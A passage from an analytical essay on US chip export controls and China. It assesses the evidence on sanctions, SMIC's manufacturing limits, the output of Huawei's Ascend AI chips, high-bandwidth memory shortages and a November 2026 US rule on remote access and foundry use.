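The other difficulty is that the US government chooses which companies to list. Hayakawa and Yang found that it was more likely to pick productive firms and firms with large subsidies. Such firms might have grown unusually fast without the sanction, so comparing them with ordinary firms could make the sanction look less harmful than it was. Matching reduces this problem, but it cannot account for traits missing from the data, such as a secret military contract or a breakthrough that American officials knew about. The 2007 study avoids much of this difficulty because officials were choosing products, not companies, which is the main reason to give it more weight.

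### From patents to AI chips

The October 2022 chip controls resemble the 2007 rule more than the Entity List because they cover a type of product and a whole country. This favours the critics, since it suggests that Chinese companies without access to Nvidia's best chips, and the Chinese suppliers hoping to replace Nvidia, have put more effort into alternatives than they otherwise would have.

But Huawei and SMIC, on which much of that effort depends, are also on the Entity List. SMIC's 2020 listing was milder than most. According to Crosignani and colleagues, it set a presumption of denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. SMIC therefore had a better chance of getting American equipment for its older processes than for the advanced ones that AI chips need.

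The averages may not apply to Huawei. The listed firms that Albertson and colleagues studied had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before they were listed. In 2022, Huawei spent more than 200 times that amount on research alone. A company of that size, with Beijing's support, can survive losses that would cripple a typical firm on the list.

Most of the evidence is also too old to capture the effects of the AI chip controls. Cao and colleagues cover listings up to 2019, and Hayakawa and Yang's data stop in 2022. Albertson and colleagues have data up to 2024, but they include no company listed after 2022 because they require three years of data after listing. Bonnet and colleagues cover the 2022 and 2023 rules, but they estimate effects on trade, not on Chinese production.

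None of these studies estimates how many working AI chips the controls added or prevented. More research makes more chips likelier eventually, but a foundry also needs machines and an acceptable yield. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation after 2007 led to lasting productivity gains.

The 2007 importers also had an easier task than Huawei and SMIC. They lost more than half of their foreign supply of the controlled goods, yet their sales fell by only 3.4 per cent, so they could evidently replace those goods or manage without them. Huawei cannot finish an AI chip without high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is SMIC's only possible supplier of EUV machines. Cao and colleagues found that sanctions did more damage in sectors where China was further behind the United States. If that pattern holds for chipmaking, the controls should do the most harm in advanced lithography, where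 even a large rise in research spending could take many years to produce a usable machine.

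## How far Huawei and SMIC have got, and what limits them

SMIC has never had an EUV machine, yet in August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Chinese state media called the phone proof that American sanctions had failed. The chip was a real advance, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, but much of the work on it came before the broad controls of October 2022. SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and it had been developing the phone chip's process since at least early 2020. The phone is therefore weak evidence that the 2022 controls sped SMIC up. It does show that the controls missed one of their targets, because American officials had hoped to push Chinese factories back to processes older than 14 nanometres.

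SMIC also owned most of the machines already. A foundry can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its 14-nanometre equipment at 7 nanometres. The 2020 restrictions on SMIC stopped few further purchases, because few machines other than EUV systems were "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Some industry sources told CSIS that SMIC later obtained American equipment through shell companies, though others denied that whole machines had been diverted.

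### What SMIC loses without EUV

TSMC's first 7-nanometre process also relied on repeated DUV exposures, so the method can work at scale. But in 2023, industry sources told CSIS that only about half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked. TSMC had reached 76 per cent in 2017, also without EUV, so part of SMIC's shortfall probably came from inexperience. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, however, judged SMIC's yield to be good and found that the same processor core ran about as well on SMIC's 7-nanometre process as on Samsung's 4-nanometre one.

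Defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the yield, or share of dies (single pieces of silicon) without defects, falls exponentially as the dies get bigger. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 0.7 raised to the power of 800/137, or about 12 per cent.

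Huawei seems to have used smaller dies in its newest AI chip because of this problem. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the larger die and 35 per cent for the smaller. Huawei would get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but the chip would be weaker.

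SMIC's capacity is also limited. In 2023 its two most advanced factories could process about 35,000 wafers a month, a third of them at 7 nanometres. CSIS's sources expected the total to reach 50,000 by the end of 2024. According to the newsletter AI Central, SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and was running a pilot 5-nanometre process on DUV machines. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

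### The Ascend chips and the dies from TSMC

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019, which TSMC made, with the 910B of 2022, which Huawei redesigned for SMIC. The rated speed of the best version rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations a second. CSET traced 40 of the extra 80 to a faster clock and 20 to an additional calculating unit in each core. The last 20 came from counting operations that Huawei had previously left out. With those operations counted for both chips, the speed rose from 340 to 400, or 18 per cent, which took Huawei at least two years. Nvidia tripled the speed of its chips between the A100 and the H100.

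The 910B also had only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in its predecessor. CSET suggests that either SMIC's yield was too low to get all the cores working, or Huawei had shrunk the die to fit more chips on each wafer.

Later Ascends drew on a wider mix of suppliers, including CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and its smaller rival XMC. Everything after the 950 is still a plan:

| Ascend chip | Date | Processor | Memory |
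|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | TSMC | HBM |
| 910B | 2022 | SMIC and TSMC | HBM |
| 910C | 2025 | Largely TSMC | HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | Mainly SMIC | Cheaper, slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | Mainly SMIC | HBM from CXMT and XMC, plus some smuggled |
| 960 | Planned for late 2027 | SMIC | HBM |
| 970 | Planned for late 2028 | SMIC | HBM |
| 990 | Planned for 2030 | SMIC, in stacked layers | Not known |

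Early Ascend sales are a poor measure of China's ability to make its own chips, because TSMC made dies for the 910B and 910C. Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained from TSMC through a front company range from just over two million (AI Frontiers) to nearly three million in 2023 and 2024 (McGuire). Epoch AI estimates that between late 2024 and the end of 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the 910B, which has one die, and 610,000 of the 910C, which has two. Those chips contain about 1.5 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 1.9 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. Even the lower estimate of TSMC's dies would cover that, so in principle SMIC need not have made any of them.

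The memory was also foreign. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of them went to Huawei. The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his concerns about domestic production of advanced chips had eased. But Huawei's best AI chip at the time depended heavily on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory.

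### McGuire's calculation

Whoever made the parts, Huawei's output can be compared with Nvidia's. McGuire did so in December 2025 by multiplying the rated performance of each company's chips by the number made. He had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and wanted to keep the controls, so his assumptions deserve a close look:

| Millions of chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
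|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei, median case | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei, high case | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |

In the high case, Huawei produces about 5 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the median case, the figure starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent. The number of chips Huawei makes in the high case rises from 18 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2027. Its compute still falls relative to Nvidia's because, under the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip goes from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times.

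These figures leave out other companies. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would add about 12 per cent to Huawei's total, while Google's chips would add 34 per cent to Nvidia's. He also uses rated performance, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips work in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent its own engineers to help.

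Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, and its planned successor would link 8,192, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. This can help with some workloads, but it does not give Huawei more chips. In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Making them would take 11 million wafers, on yield assumptions he considered generous. TSMC's entire output is about 17 million wafers a year, and SMIC's two advanced factories could together process 600,000 a year, or 50,000 a month.

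This evidence counts strongly against the claim that the controls have already cost the United States its lead. It has less bearing on weak backfire, because Huawei's chip output still grows fivefold in two years in the high case, and McGuire does not estimate how fast it would have grown without the controls.

### Output in 2026 and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 fall within McGuire's range. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends, with the processing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would then be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent. Epoch AI also puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000, the figure McGuire used as his extreme case. His median for that year was evidently too low, but his conclusion still holds.

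The mix of chips has changed more than the total. About 990,000 of the 1.5 million use memory that Chinese companies could supply, and their processors come mainly from SMIC. These chips are much better evidence of indigenization than the sales of 2024 and 2025. But 750,000 of them are 950PRs, which lack HBM because Huawei cannot get enough of it. The 950PR moves data to and from memory at half the speed of the 910C, so it suits only some work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model starts to answer.

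HBM is the tightest constraint because the stockpile runs out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascends this year, equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s. That figure could nearly triple each year and approach 1 million H100s by 2028, but this would still be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Smuggling would help Huawei, but not enough to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 of this year's Ascend chips to newly smuggled HBM, though it calls that estimate highly speculative. It also considers an implausibly large case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, for more than $40 billion, and still reaches only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

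SMIC's results look much better. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and 90.8 per cent of it came from Chinese customers. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who think the shift to Chinese chips is irreversible whatever Washington does. It also quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, who attributed the unexpected demand to AI-related power chips, specialty memory and controllers. SMIC can make many of these parts on older processes, so its record revenue does not mean that its output of Ascend chips was also a record.

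SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity that quarter, according to iFeng's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). The figure covers all its processes, but it suggests that a shortage of machines limits SMIC's output more than weak demand does.

### Chinese machines and stacked chips

Industry experts told CSIS that in 2023 all Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. But Doug Fuller of Copenhagen Business School estimated that their share of the Chinese market rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. Almost all of that rise came before the October 2022 controls, so those controls cannot have been the cause, though the earlier sanctions on Huawei and SMIC could have been. By 2021 YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, had reportedly kept more than 800 people working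 full time for two years on removing American technology from its supply chain.

Lithography remains the hardest part. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei hopes to make denser chips without them. Its LogicFolding design splits a processor between two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, so more transistors fit in the same area. Huawei has used the design in the processor for its Mate 90 phone and reports that it increased transistor density by 54 per cent. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

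A phone chip is a much easier place to start than an Ascend. Both layers of a stacked chip have to work, so if 70 per cent of small dies are good, about half of the pairs will be, but if only 12 per cent of large dies are good, the share falls to little more than 1 per cent. An Ascend also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about ten for a phone chip.

Export controls may have prompted Huawei to develop LogicFolding, since it has more reason to stack old circuits if it cannot buy new ones. Most of the bonding machines it needs also fall outside the controls. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028, so Huawei might well have started stacking circuits even without the controls.

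### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also get around these limits by renting Nvidia chips abroad or having a foreign foundry make chips they had designed. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricted both.

Exporters now need a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

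The foundry provisions closed a gap that McGuire had overlooked. Some Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to a source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), although McGuire wrote that the controls forced all Chinese AI chip production into Chinese factories. Previously, TSMC could check a design itself and accept the order if the chip fell below the American limits. Under the new rule, officials presume that these customers' advanced chips are controlled. TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence. Samsung told some Chinese customers that it would pause deliveries of certain processors while it applied for licences, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026).

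Shares in the Chinese AI chip designers Enflame, MetaX and Moore Threads fell sharply the day the rule took effect, as Eastmoney's *国产算力板块暴跌 业界称“三星开始穿透严查代工”的市场传闻不准确* (2026) reported. That week, chip designers' shares fell more than 13 per cent while chip manufacturers' shares rose 8.49 per cent, according to CFi.CN's *美国新规压制设计端 制造端国产替代加速* (2026). The turmoil over Nvidia's chief executive also unsettled the market, but investors clearly thought that the designers had depended on foreign foundries and that SMIC would get their orders.

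SMIC may not be able to fill those orders. If its 7-nanometre lines are as full as its factories overall, a new customer's chips will displace someone else's, perhaps Huawei's. China would then make fewer AI chips in the short run, because it would have lost TSMC's capacity without adding any of its own. The extra demand could still raise output later if SMIC can get the equipment to expand.

### If SMIC had bought EUV machines

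Much of the case made by defenders of the controls is that Huawei can serve the buyers whom chip controls send to it only if SMIC has the machines to make its chips. Their main example is the blocked sale of an EUV machine to SMIC. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European laboratories, including IMEC in Belgium. AI Frontiers argues that better machines would also have helped CXMT make HBM, and that Western chipmakers might have invested less if they had expected SMIC to drive down their profits.

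Huawei's record makes part of this plausible. On paper, its Ascend 910 was the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019, so design was not what limited Huawei. The idea that EUV machines alone would have made SMIC second only to TSMC is less plausible. Samsung's process uses EUV but had poor yield, which SemiAnalysis said was why SMIC's older process looked competitive. SMIC would have needed years of practice as well as the machines. Still, even a mediocre EUV process would probably have put SMIC ahead of where it is now.

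Critics reply that Chinese tools will eventually remove the limit. This may happen soonest in memory, where SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Lithography will take much longer. McGuire thinks China could conceivably learn to make everything in the supply chain except an EUV machine.

Critics of the controls can also argue that with ASML's machines, SMIC would be making more chips today but would depend on ASML for parts and servicing, and Chinese lithography companies would have had less reason to attempt a replacement. If those companies succeed in the 2030s, foreign governments will permanently lose that leverage over SMIC. In the meantime, China is losing a lot of chip production. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia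 is likely to produce in 2028.
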